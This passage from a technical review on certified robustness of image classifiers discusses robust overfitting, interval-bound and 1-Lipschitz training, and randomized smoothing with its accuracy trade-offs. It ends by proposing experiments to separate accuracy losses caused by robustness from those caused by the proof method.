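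On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under attack fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The decline was milder on CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_2$ norm at 128/255, from 71.6% to 68.9%. Accuracy under attack also declined with TRADES, one-step attacks and smoother learning-rate schedules. Larger networks reached a higher peak but still declined afterwards.

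The simplest remedy for overfitting was to stop training early. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop, and came within 0.2 points of the best result seen during training. With early stopping, a network trained with plain PGD did about as well as TRADES, whose published result also relied on early stopping. None of the other usual remedies, such as penalizing large weights or masking parts of the images, beat early stopping when used alone.

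Altstidl and colleagues looked for the same decline in their Lipschitz networks and found almost none. Certified accuracy after the last epoch was always less than half a point below the best, even without generated data. This held for all four networks over hundreds or thousands of epochs, which is fairly strong evidence that this kind of certified training doesn't overfit in the way adversarial training does.

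The networks can still fit their training images far better than new ones. In the principal components experiment, the 1-Lipschitz network that used all the components had 93% certified accuracy on its training images and 62% on test images. Prach and Lampert also trained two networks for 3,000 epochs without the usual random cropping and flipping, aiming for margins large enough to certify a radius of 1. One had almost perfect certified accuracy at that radius on the training set, and both did much worse on test images at every radius.

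Fitting the data robustly took a very large number of epochs, and networks trained for an ordinary length of time may well stop short of it, which could explain the tendency to underfit that Hu, Leino and colleagues describe. The result also shows that 1-Lipschitz networks have enough capacity to be provably robust on every CIFAR-10 training image, so their weakness is in generalising from those 50,000 images. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in adversarially trained networks, which did much better on training images than on test images.

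Hu, Hu and Fredrikson do report robust overfitting in LipNeXt, though in a different sense. As they enlarged the network without adding data, clean accuracy rose and certified accuracy eventually fell. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% and lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Either overfitting or a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness would produce this pattern, but overfitting is the likelier cause because the decline disappeared when they added generated images. With those images, doubling the network again raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and certified accuracy at 108/255 by 0.9. In adversarial training, by contrast, larger networks improved even without more data.

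IBP seems to underfit, since the deeper networks of Mao and colleagues did worse even on their training images. De Palma and colleagues found that shallower networks and longer training improved Exp-IBP's resistance to attack relative to adversarial training, and that pure IBP then beat ten-step PGD training at large radii on CIFAR-10. Some of that advantage could be due to robust overfitting in the PGD-trained networks, if the longer schedule caused it. A plot of certified accuracy on training and test images over a long IBP run would show whether IBP underfits or overfits.

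Robust overfitting also makes an adversarially trained network harder to certify afterwards. Nandy and colleagues compared networks from the end of training with early-stopped ones. They passed noisy images through each network to update its batch-normalization averages, then certified it in the $\ell_2$ norm with randomized smoothing. The overfitted networks had lower certified accuracy, especially at larger radii. Nandy and colleagues take this as a sign that empirical and certified robustness are closely related. The result is good evidence for randomized smoothing, which depends on how well a network tolerates random noise. However, a relaxation could still fail to certify either version, and the experiment involved no certified training.

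### Sudden failure with one-step attacks

Catastrophic overfitting, the collapse that can follow training with a one-step attack, is faster and more complete than robust overfitting. De Palma and colleagues trained PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack for 30 epochs. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the network's accuracy under multi-step attacks fell to nearly zero about halfway through training. At 24/255, it was zero by the third epoch, while accuracy under the one-step attack was still very high.

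Adding a penalty on the interval bounds prevented the collapse at both radii. MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP both worked, as did ForwAbs, a simpler penalty that De Palma and colleagues devised. ForwAbs starts with the width of the attacker's region and multiplies it by the absolute values of the weights, layer by layer, as if every neuron were always on:

$$\bar\delta_1=2\varepsilon\,|W_1|\mathbf 1,\qquad \bar\delta_k=|W_k|\,\bar\delta_{k-1}$$

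It then adds the total width at the output, times a constant, to the adversarial loss. This takes about half as much computation as IBP bounds.

It probably works because networks with small interval bounds tend to be more linear. A one-step attack follows a straight line, so it finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear within the radius, and earlier research had linked catastrophic overfitting to a breakdown of this linearity. Consistent with this, De Palma and colleagues found that adversarial training with more attack steps produced lower IBP losses, even though it never used the bounds.

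Here too, the pressure from the bounds can be too strong. At 8/255, Exp-IBP avoided the collapse only with extremely tight bounds, and it gave lower accuracy under attack than the other two penalties. At 24/255 it was the best of the three. When De Palma and colleagues combined such penalties with N-FGSM, a one-step attack with added noise, they achieved better robustness at 24/255 than five-step PGD training, with less computation. At that radius, a technique from certified training fixed a fault in adversarial training, and the restriction did more good than harm.

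Pure IBP and 1-Lipschitz networks trained on their margins can't fail in this way because their training uses no attacks. Training with expressive losses does use attacks, often one-step ones, but previous work with these losses shows no collapse.

### Which findings carry over

The table marks a finding as open where the experiments above don't test it directly.

| Finding about adversarial training | Relaxation-based training | 1-Lipschitz networks |
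|---|---|---|
| Robustness can require far more data than accuracy (theorems) | Transfers | Transfers |
| Generated images raise robust and clean accuracy | Open | Transfers in part: gains of up to about five points, levelling off at a million images in small-scale runs |
| Images labelled by an ordinary network raise robust accuracy | Open | Open |
| Larger networks are more accurate and more robust | Transfers in part: width helps a little, depth soon stops helping | Transfers in part: large gains on ImageNet, but small datasets need extra images |
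| Robust accuracy falls late in training | Open, with signs of underfitting instead | Fails: a fall of less than half a point |
| Robustness is much higher on training images than on test images | Open | Transfers |
| One-step attacks cause a sudden collapse | Fails: IBP uses no attack, and tuned expressive losses prevent the collapse | Fails: margin training uses no attack |

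## Randomized smoothing as a test of the three views

Interval bounds and 1-Lipschitz layers both restrict the network they certify, so it is hard to tell whether accuracy falls because of the guarantee or because of the restriction. Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier of any size and design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses, and this guarantee assumes nothing about the network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) writes the certificate as a function of the class probabilities alone. If certification by smoothing still lowers clean accuracy, loose bounds on neurons can't be the cause.

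### From votes to a radius

Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the network on the noisy copy and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the class that wins most often. If the winner has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

in the $\ell_2$ norm can alter the answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the bell curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is $0.25\times2.56\approx0.64$.

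The proof uses the network that a given change would harm most. With two classes, this network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the change. A change of length $t$ then lowers the top class's probability from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-t/\sigma)$, which reaches one half at $t=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the class probabilities alone. A particular network may be robust beyond this radius, so smoothing can leave robust predictions uncertified.

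Smoothing a two-class linear classifier does not change its predictions, and it certifies the exact distance from each input to the decision boundary. The best robust classifier in the task of Tsipras and colleagues is linear, so smoothing would certify it without further loss of accuracy.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and set $p_B=1-p_A$. The chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1% per image, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson consider too high for security-critical uses. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about $4\sigma$, even if every copy gets the same label.

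### Noise level and accuracy

To certify a radius of 0.5, the correct class needs 97.7% of the votes at $\sigma=0.25$, but only 69.1% at $\sigma=1$. More noise therefore lowers the required majority, but it also makes each copy harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images at three noise levels:

| σ | Clean | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 3 |
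|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 12% |

Nandy and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 had 75.2% clean accuracy, so the losses are roughly 8, 18 and 31 points. Cohen and colleagues compare this pattern to the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues found in adversarial training. The two look similar, but robustness is unlikely to explain all of the accuracy loss. When Nandy and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 adversarially at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3, it kept 59.8% clean accuracy, about 16 points more than the smoothed classifier at $\sigma=1$.

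Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with the relaxation-based training of Wong and colleagues on CIFAR-10. With the same small residual network, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. Those radii matter here because clean accuracy is essentially certified accuracy at radius zero. With a 110-layer network, smoothing beat the relaxation method at every radius. Its advantage at the smallest radii therefore came from being able to use a larger network, which is an indirect benefit of the proof method.

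### Adversarial training for the smoothed classifier

The most direct transfer from adversarial training to certificates is by Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They attacked the smoothed classifier during training, instead of the network inside it. With $F_y$ for the probability that the network gives the correct class, the attack looks for the altered image $x'$, within the allowed radius of the original, that maximises

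$$-\log\,\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[F_y(x'+\delta)\big]$$

The average is inside the logarithm, so an attack gains little by making the network badly wrong on one noisy copy while the others remain right. Salman and colleagues estimated the average from one to eight copies, then trained the network on noisy versions of the attacked image. They did not change Cohen and colleagues' certification method, so any gain had to come from a better network.

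The table compares the best ImageNet classifier from each group at three radii.

| Radius | Clean: noise only | Clean: with attacks | Certified: noise only | Certified: with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (127/255) | 67% | 65% | 49% | 56% |
| 1 | 57% | 55% | 37% | 45% |
| 3 | 44% | 42% | 12% | 20% |

Certified accuracy rose by seven or eight points, and clean accuracy fell by two. The test used only 500 images, so the two-point drop could be due to chance, although Salman and colleagues regard it as the familiar side effect of adversarial training.

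The CIFAR-10 results in the full version of the paper are more informative, because they vary the attack radius while the noise stays at $\sigma=0.25$. These are the figures for ten attack steps and four noisy copies:

| Attack radius in training | Clean | Certified, 0.25 | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Cohen and colleagues) | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 64% | 50% | 37% |
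| 0.5 | 78% | 68% | 53% | 41% |
| 1 | 72% | 65% | 56% | 48% |
| 2 | 61% | 56% | 51% | 47% |

Training with moderate attacks improved both clean and certified accuracy, so the network trained on noise alone had not reached an unavoidable trade-off. This fits the third view, although Salman and colleagues also changed the length of training, which may explain some of the gain. Raising the attack radius from 0.5 to 1 then lowered clean accuracy by six points and raised certified accuracy at 0.75 by seven. Both runs used the same noise and certificate, so this part of the loss fits the first view. At an attack radius of 2, the network was worse on every measure than at 1, so greater robustness at these radii can't explain the further loss of clean accuracy. Other training settings changed individual figures by several points.

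Extra data, which helps adversarial training, also helped randomized smoothing. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary network raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 73% to 80%. With ImageNet pre-training as well, the classifier reached 91% clean and 81% certified accuracy. The largest LipNeXt reaches a similar 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but at a smaller radius of 0.14.

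### Shrinking decision regions

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves that smoothing with enough noise shrinks any decision region that fits inside a ball. Suppose a network assigns one class to a ball of radius $r$ and a second class to everything else. If most noisy copies of even the central point fall outside the ball, the smoothed classifier never predicts the first class. A typical noise vector in $d$ dimensions has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so this happens at smaller $\sigma$ as the dimension grows. The threshold is $\sigma=0.65r$ in three dimensions and $0.14r$ in fifty.

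The two concentric spheres that De Bartolomeis and colleagues used have this geometry, in ten dimensions. A network with the ideal spherical boundary would be perfectly accurate and robust, but smoothing it with $\sigma$ above about a third of the boundary's radius would make it assign every point to the outer class. The noise causes this loss of accuracy, since no relaxation is involved and robustness doesn't require the loss.

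Smoothing can also shrink decision regions that extend to infinity. Mohapatra and colleagues showed that, with two classes, a region narrow enough to fit inside a cone recedes in proportion to $\sigma$. A flat boundary doesn't move, so smoothing doesn't shrink the decision regions of a linear classifier.

Compact classes should lose more accuracy than spread-out ones, and the CIFAR-10 results vary widely between classes. An ordinary network's accuracy ranged from 78% on its worst class to 96% on its best. After training and smoothing with $\sigma=0.12$, the range was about 68% to 93%, and with $\sigma=1$ it was about 21% to 73%. Cats were the worst class at both noise levels.

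The average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero, peaked at 0.51 with $\sigma=0.5$ and dropped to 0.32 with $\sigma=3$. For correctly classified images alone, it kept growing, from 0.34 at $\sigma=0.12$ to 1.80 at $\sigma=3$. Beyond the peak, the additional misclassifications lowered the overall average more than the larger radii raised it.

Training on noisy images can push a compact class's boundary outward and undo part, but not all, of the shrinkage. Without this training, more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had zero accuracy at $\sigma=0.5$. Using 25 noisy copies of each training image instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy from 46% to 52% at $\sigma=0.5$, but using 50 copies lowered it to zero. The experiments don't establish that geometry causes all the unevenness, since ordinary networks also have trouble with cats.

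### Why smoothing struggles in the ℓ∞ norm

Smoothing handles $\ell_\infty$ attacks badly in high dimensions. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) explains why with a network that sums all $d$ pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise mostly cancels, so the sum varies by only about $\sigma\sqrt d$. An attacker who raises every value by $\varepsilon$ shifts the sum by $\varepsilon d$, which overcomes the noise once $\varepsilon$ is around $\sigma/\sqrt d$. A certificate that must hold for every network, including this one, therefore cannot guarantee an $\ell_\infty$ radius much larger than $\sigma/\sqrt d$.

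Kumar and colleagues proved that the largest certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ for a broad class of noise distributions, and that Gaussian noise is close to the best of the common ones. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion for any noise distribution. If the radius is to stay fixed, the variance of the noise on almost every pixel must grow in proportion to $d$, and the noise eventually obscures the image. Smoothing therefore cannot certify an $\ell_\infty$ radius much larger than the one obtained by dividing the $\ell_2$ radius by $\sqrt d$.

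For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so the $\ell_2$ radius of 0.64 in the earlier example corresponds to an $\ell_\infty$ radius of about 3/255. Certifying 8/255 requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified 24% of test images at 1.75 without extra data, with 53% clean accuracy. SortNet certifies 40.39% at 8/255 with slightly higher clean accuracy, so the data do not cause this shortfall. The shortfall supports the second view, but the weakness comes from using a certificate based only on votes. Blum and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a better method that also uses knowledge of the particular network.

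At 2/255, by contrast, smoothing does better. The best classifier of Salman and colleagues, chosen from a set that included some trained with extra images, had 86.2% clean and 68.2% certified accuracy. De Palma's certified student had 81.55% and 64.60%, and his adversarially trained teacher had 88.23% clean accuracy. The networks and data differ, and smoothing's certificates are only probabilistic. But the smoothed classifier, from 2019, came within about two points of the teacher's clean accuracy, so it is implausible that robustness at this radius requires the larger loss seen in relaxation-based training.

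### Removing the noise before classifying

A network that classifies noisy images must distinguish the picture from the noise. Denoised smoothing uses a separate network to remove the noise first. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser, followed by an ordinary classifier. Neither network needs training on adversarial examples, and the certificate still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

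In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) re-ran this method with off-the-shelf networks. The table compares their results with those of Cohen and colleagues at the same noise levels and gives certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

| Dataset | σ | Clean: noise-trained | Clean: denoised | Certified: noise-trained | Certified: denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 75% | 86.6% | 43% | 57.0% |
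| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 65% | 73.5% | 41% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 47% | 48.0% | 34% | 32.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 57% | 74.4% | 46% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 44% | 56.0% | 38% | 47.8% |

At the lower noise levels, much of the earlier accuracy loss was avoidable. But the newer classifiers are far larger, so part of the accuracy gain would have appeared without any noise. On ImageNet, a 305-million-parameter transformer replaced the ResNet-50, and a 552-million-parameter denoiser processes each image before the transformer classifies it.

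On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1$, the much stronger networks gained almost nothing, most likely because so much noise destroys information in a 32-by-32 image that no denoiser can restore. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images might still recover some accuracy. ImageNet images can still be classified under more noise because they have more pixels. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels shrinks an image from 224 to 56 pixels across and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four, but leaves the object recognisable.

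### Choosing the noise for each image

The noise level that gives the largest certificate varies from image to image, so using a single $\sigma$ loses accuracy on some of them. But adapting $\sigma$ to the input can invalidate the proof. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out that an attacked image may then receive different noise from the original, whereas the theorem assumes the same noise for both.

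Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate remains valid if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region. They enforce this with two rounds of smoothing. In the first, they choose $\sigma$ from a short list and certify a radius within which that choice can't change. In the second, they classify the image using the chosen noise and certify a radius within which the class can't change. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two, and its permitted chance of error is the sum of those for the two rounds. On CIFAR-10 this took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

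The ImageNet results compare their fine-tuned version with fixed noise and with Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method:

| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

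Dual smoothing gives one classifier useful certificates at every radius listed, and neither fixed noise level covers that whole range as well. But fixed noise at 0.5 is better up to radius 1.5, and fixed noise at 1 is better at radius 2. If only one known radius matters, adapting the noise hasn't yet reduced the accuracy loss. The idea that the noise trade-off is unnecessary therefore has only modest support so far.

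### Loss from noise as a separate kind of loss

Smoothing requires a network to recognise images after random changes much larger than the small worst-case changes used in adversarial training. At $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, a typical noise vector has a length of about 28, more than forty times the radius of 0.64 certified when the top class gets 90% of the vote.

Training a network to resist small adversarial changes doesn't make it robust to large random noise. Nandy and colleagues smoothed several CIFAR-10 networks with $\sigma=0.5$. A network trained on noise classified 62.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 30.4% for a network adversarially trained in the $\ell_2$ norm and 13.8% for one trained in $\ell_\infty$. An ordinary network classified 10.5% correctly, barely better than guessing. The adversarially trained networks were already robust to small changes, so they lost accuracy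 here because of the noise.

The robustness of adversarially trained networks became useful for certification once Nandy and colleagues applied their batch-normalization update and chose a noise level for each test image. The ordinary network and the $\ell_2$-trained one then had similar accuracy at radius zero (59.6% and 62.0%), but their certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 7.8% and 53.6%. These certificates are sound only if every attacked version of an image would receive the same noise level as the original. Together with the gains of Salman and colleagues, these results suggest that adversarial training gives a network robustness that smoothing can certify, provided that the network can also classify noisy images well.

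The accuracy loss from noise also differs from the loss caused by relaxations. Unstable neurons and extra layers don't loosen a smoothing certificate, so a larger network can help directly. A better denoiser or higher image resolution can also help, but tighter neuron bounds would not. Smoothing does comparatively well in $\ell_2$ on ImageNet, where relaxations are hard to use, and poorly at $\ell_\infty$ radii of 8/255.

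On ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, denoised smoothing has 74.4% clean and 52.4% certified accuracy, while the largest LipNeXt has 41.0% and 22.4%. Any loss of clean accuracy that robustness itself requires would apply to all classifiers, including the smoothed one, so the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy puts an upper limit on that loss. Most of LipNeXt's loss at this radius must therefore come from its architecture, training or data.

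## Experiments that would answer the question

In most published comparisons, adversarial and certified training also differ in tuning, schedule or data, which makes their accuracy losses hard to separate. Five proposed experiments could separate them better, and researchers have already run parts of each.

### Precision and verification cost

An accuracy measured on $n$ test images has a standard error of

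$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy. Near 50%, this is 0.5 points on 10,000 images and 2.2 points on 500. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so a network that scores 50% on 500 images could have a true accuracy anywhere from 46% to 54%.

Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise than using separate test sets, because only the images on which their results differ add noise. If they differ on a share $q$ of the $n$ images, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{q/n}$. Counts published by Mao and colleagues for six certified networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 imply that, for an average pair, about 11% of the images had a certificate from one network but not the other. That gives a standard error of about 0.33 points, half of what separate test sets would give.

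Certified accuracy also varies between training runs. Over three runs at 2/255, its standard deviation was 0.68 points for IBP and 0.37 for MTL-IBP. One run per method is enough to detect a loss of 10 or 20 points, but detecting a one-point difference takes several runs and the full test set.

Clean accuracy and attack accuracy take little computation to measure, but certified accuracy can take a great deal. De Palma allows the verifier 600 seconds per image, and Mao's group allows 1,000. If every image ran to the limit, verifying one network on a single graphics card would take 69 to 116 days for all 10,000 images, or 3.5 to 5.8 days for 500.

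The actual running time is usually shorter. The verifier can skip images that the network gets wrong or on which an attack has already fooled the network, and simple bounds settle many others. Certifying the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took about three days. But the PGD-trained network still classified 7,241 images correctly under attack, and if the verifier timed out on all of them, the run would take 50 to 84 days.

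This is why De Palma certified his adversarially trained teachers on only 500 images, and small samples can mislead. If a verifier certifies none of 10 images, the true certified accuracy could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, compared with 0.6% if it certifies none of 500.

### One architecture across radii and values of α

The most direct experiment would train CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with MTL-IBP at radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At each radius it would use six values of $\alpha$ from 0 (adversarial training) to 1 (pure IBP). Most of the values should be close to 0, because the best $\alpha$ in CTBENCH was only 0.01 at 2/255, compared with 0.5 at 8/255. An undefended network would get the same tuning effort as the others. With three runs of each, this makes 75 networks. Verification might take 240 days on one card, or twelve days on twenty, if the $\alpha=0$ networks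 are certified on only 500 images.

We should test every network at all four radii, whatever radius it was trained for. We could then plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy at a fixed test radius and compare networks that are equally robust.

Comparing networks only at the same training radius can understate the accuracy loss due to certification. At 8/255 in CTBENCH, for example, the EDAC network was about 25 points ahead of the MTL-IBP network in clean accuracy and was also more accurate under attack. Training EDAC at a smaller radius, until the two were equally accurate under attack at 8/255, would probably widen the gap in clean accuracy.

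If robustness itself causes both losses, networks with the same robust accuracy should have about the same clean accuracy, whatever their $\alpha$. If the proof method causes the extra loss, clean accuracy should fall as $\alpha$ rises among equally robust networks. If neither loss is necessary, both should shrink as tuning improves. A loss that remained after good tuning would be evidence that it is necessary, but not proof, since a better training method might still exist.

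CTBENCH covers part of this design. Mao and colleagues tuned two adversarial and six certified methods on one architecture and measured clean and certified accuracy over a range of $\alpha$ at 2/255. They didn't tune the undefended network or compare networks at equal robust accuracy. They also gave the certified networks different initial weights from the adversarially trained ones, chosen to keep interval bounds from growing too fast. The $\alpha=0$ networks should therefore be trained from both kinds of initial weights.

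Matching the networks by robust accuracy would still mean relying on attacks to estimate it, because an adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere below its accuracy under attack.

### Artificial data with a known limit

On artificial data, we can calculate the clean accuracy of the best robust classifier, $A^*$, and split the total loss into three parts:

$$A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{cert}}=(A_{\text{best}}-A^*)+(A^*-A_{\text{adv}})+(A_{\text{adv}}-A_{\text{cert}})$$

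Here $A_{\text{best}}$ is the highest clean accuracy that any classifier can reach, and $A_{\text{adv}}$ and $A_{\text{cert}}$ are the clean accuracies after adversarial and certified training. The first bracket is the unavoidable loss, the second is the avoidable part of the loss due to robustness, and the third is the loss due to certification.

The experiment would use concentric spheres with a wide enough gap, where the unavoidable accuracy loss is zero, and the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where it is about five points. On each task, it would compare ordinary training, PGD, IBP, a tighter relaxation and a 1-Lipschitz network, using several network widths and amounts of data. Test examples can be generated as needed, and 100,000 fresh ones bring the standard error below 0.2 points.

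The tasks also differ in the shape of the best robust boundary, which is flat on the Tsipras task and curved on the spheres. Interval bounds can certify the flat boundary exactly. If the proof method causes the loss, certified training should lose extra accuracy on the spheres but little on the Tsipras task. If robustness is the only cause, every robust method should lose about five points on the Tsipras task and nothing on the spheres. If neither loss is necessary when the classes are separated, the losses on the spheres should disappear with wider networks, more data or better optimisation.

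De Bartolomeis and colleagues have already found a large gap between COAP and adversarial training on the spheres, which is hard to explain by robustness alone. They argue that the gap doesn't come from a limited sample, but this is doubtful because they used 500 examples in ten dimensions. With 250 points on each sphere, a point's nearest neighbour on the same sphere is typically about 40 degrees away. Adversarial training did better with the same data, but COAP's relaxation may need more examples to produce the same boundary.

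A version in two dimensions could rule out a shortage of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* includes a theorem about inputs between 0 and 1 for which some classifier is robust at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\delta$. With at least

$$37\,\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^{d}$$

training examples in $d$ dimensions, a nearest-neighbour classifier has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at half that radius. For two inputs and $\delta=0.1$, this takes 3,700 examples. For ten inputs it takes 370 billion. If a network trained on 3,700 points from two concentric circles with this margin lost much more than one point at radius 0.05, the fault would have to be in the network or its training.

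### Exact training on small networks

Adversarial training underestimates the worst-case loss, while certified training overestimates it. On a small enough network, we could train on the exact worst-case loss and see which of the two methods the result resembles.

A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can describe a ReLU network exactly. For a neuron with input $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$ and output $y$, the constraints are

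$$y\ge0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\le u\,a,\quad y\le z-l\,(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}$$

The constraints force $y=z$ when $a=1$ and $y=0$ when $a=0$. Minimising the correct class's lead under these constraints gives the exact worst case. If we let $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints describe the triangle relaxation, and the minimum becomes a lower bound on the lead. The proposed experiment would train identical networks, with the same starting weights and data, on the exact loss, the triangle relaxation and a PGD attack.

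Two classes are enough, and they keep the calculation simple because the loss then depends only on the lead. The network with 100 hidden neurons that De Bartolomeis and colleagues used on the spheres would be a good starting point. Training for 100 passes through 500 examples requires solving 50,000 programs, which takes 14 hours at one second each. The same schedule on the 60,000 MNIST training images would take 69 days, so full-size image datasets would need a much faster solver.

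The experiment should also verify the finished networks exactly. Brau and colleagues point out that a complete verifier can find the radius at which an input stops being robust through repeated checks, each of which halves the range of possible values. Ten checks narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. We could then compare the networks' full distributions of robust radii, with no uncertainty about missed attacks.

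If exact training keeps the clean accuracy of adversarial training and only the relaxation loses more, the proof method causes the extra loss. If exact training loses as much accuracy as the relaxation, robustness is the better explanation, and adversarial training was more accurate only because its attacks missed some harmful changes. If neither accuracy loss is necessary, exact training should come close to the known limit once the network is wide enough. If a wide network still fell short, the likely cause would be optimisation or too little data, because the training objective would be correct.

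Exact evaluation is already feasible for some networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier at radius 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and certified all the others, which gave its exact error under attack. They also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack did. For the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network in CTBENCH at 2/255, only 11 of the 10,000 images were neither certified nor broken by an attack. These exact methods measured the robustness of networks that were already trained, so the missing experiment is to train a network on the exact loss.

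### Learning curves on the same data

A fourth experiment would train networks on nested CIFAR-10 subsets of 3,125, 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 images. On each subset, we would compare ordinary training, PGD, MTL-IBP and a 1-Lipschitz network, using the same long schedule, measured in training steps, for every run. We would record training and test accuracy at regular intervals.

The main result would be the slope of each learning curve, in percentage points per doubling of the data. If test-set noise and variation between runs each contribute about 0.5 points, a slope fitted to five subset sizes has a standard error of about 0.2 points. We could then detect a difference between two methods of roughly 0.6 points per doubling. With only 500 test images, the difference would have to be about two points per doubling for us to detect it.

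If robustness itself lowers accuracy, the clean accuracy of both adversarially trained and certified networks should level off below that of ordinary networks, however much data we add. If the proof method prevents certified networks from fitting the data, their accuracy should rise more slowly with added data than that of adversarially trained networks, and it should be low on training images too. If the losses come from a shortage of data, both kinds of network should be very accurate on training images, and the gap between them and ordinary networks should keep shrinking as we add data.

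Prach and Lampert have run the 1-Lipschitz part for up to 3,000 epochs. They chose the learning rate in 100-epoch trials on a validation set, so it may not have been the best for the long runs. They didn't train adversarial networks on the same subsets, and the study of robust overfitting by Rice and colleagues didn't include certified networks. Long runs of IBP and MTL-IBP matter most, because it is still unclear whether these methods overfit.

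Running branch-and-bound at every checkpoint would take too long, and interval bounds alone would badly understate the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP. Certifying the same 500 test images at five or six checkpoints is a reasonable compromise. It should detect a drop as large as the eight points that Rice and colleagues found for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but it could miss a drop of one or two points.

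Experimenters should tune regularisation strength separately for each subset, because small datasets usually need more regularisation. Otherwise a method whose settings happened to suit 50,000 images would appear to have a steeper learning curve.

### One 1-Lipschitz architecture with two objectives

The usual way to train a 1-Lipschitz network both limits the architecture and rewards large margins. Training the same architecture adversarially, without rewarding large margins, would separate the two effects. The table gives clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 from Prach and Lampert and marks the missing runs.

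| Training objective | Ordinary architecture | 1-Lipschitz architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 94% | 93.2% |
| Resistance to attacks, $\ell_2$ radius 36/255 | Missing | Missing |
| Large margins | – | 76.8% |

For the adversarial runs, the 1-Lipschitz network should use the loss with $t=0$, which does not depend on the absolute size of the scores. Ordinary cross-entropy on the unscaled scores would itself reward large margins, which would make the comparison less clear.

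Besides the usual accuracies, we should report each image's certified radius divided by the size of the smallest successful attack found. The certified radius never exceeds the true distance to the decision boundary, and Brau and colleagues explain that it falls short when the score changes more slowly than the Lipschitz limit allows. A ratio near 1 means that the certificate covers almost all of the robustness. If the certified radius is 0.10 and the smallest attack found has size 0.25, the ratio is 0.4, but a smaller attack may exist, which would make the ratio higher.

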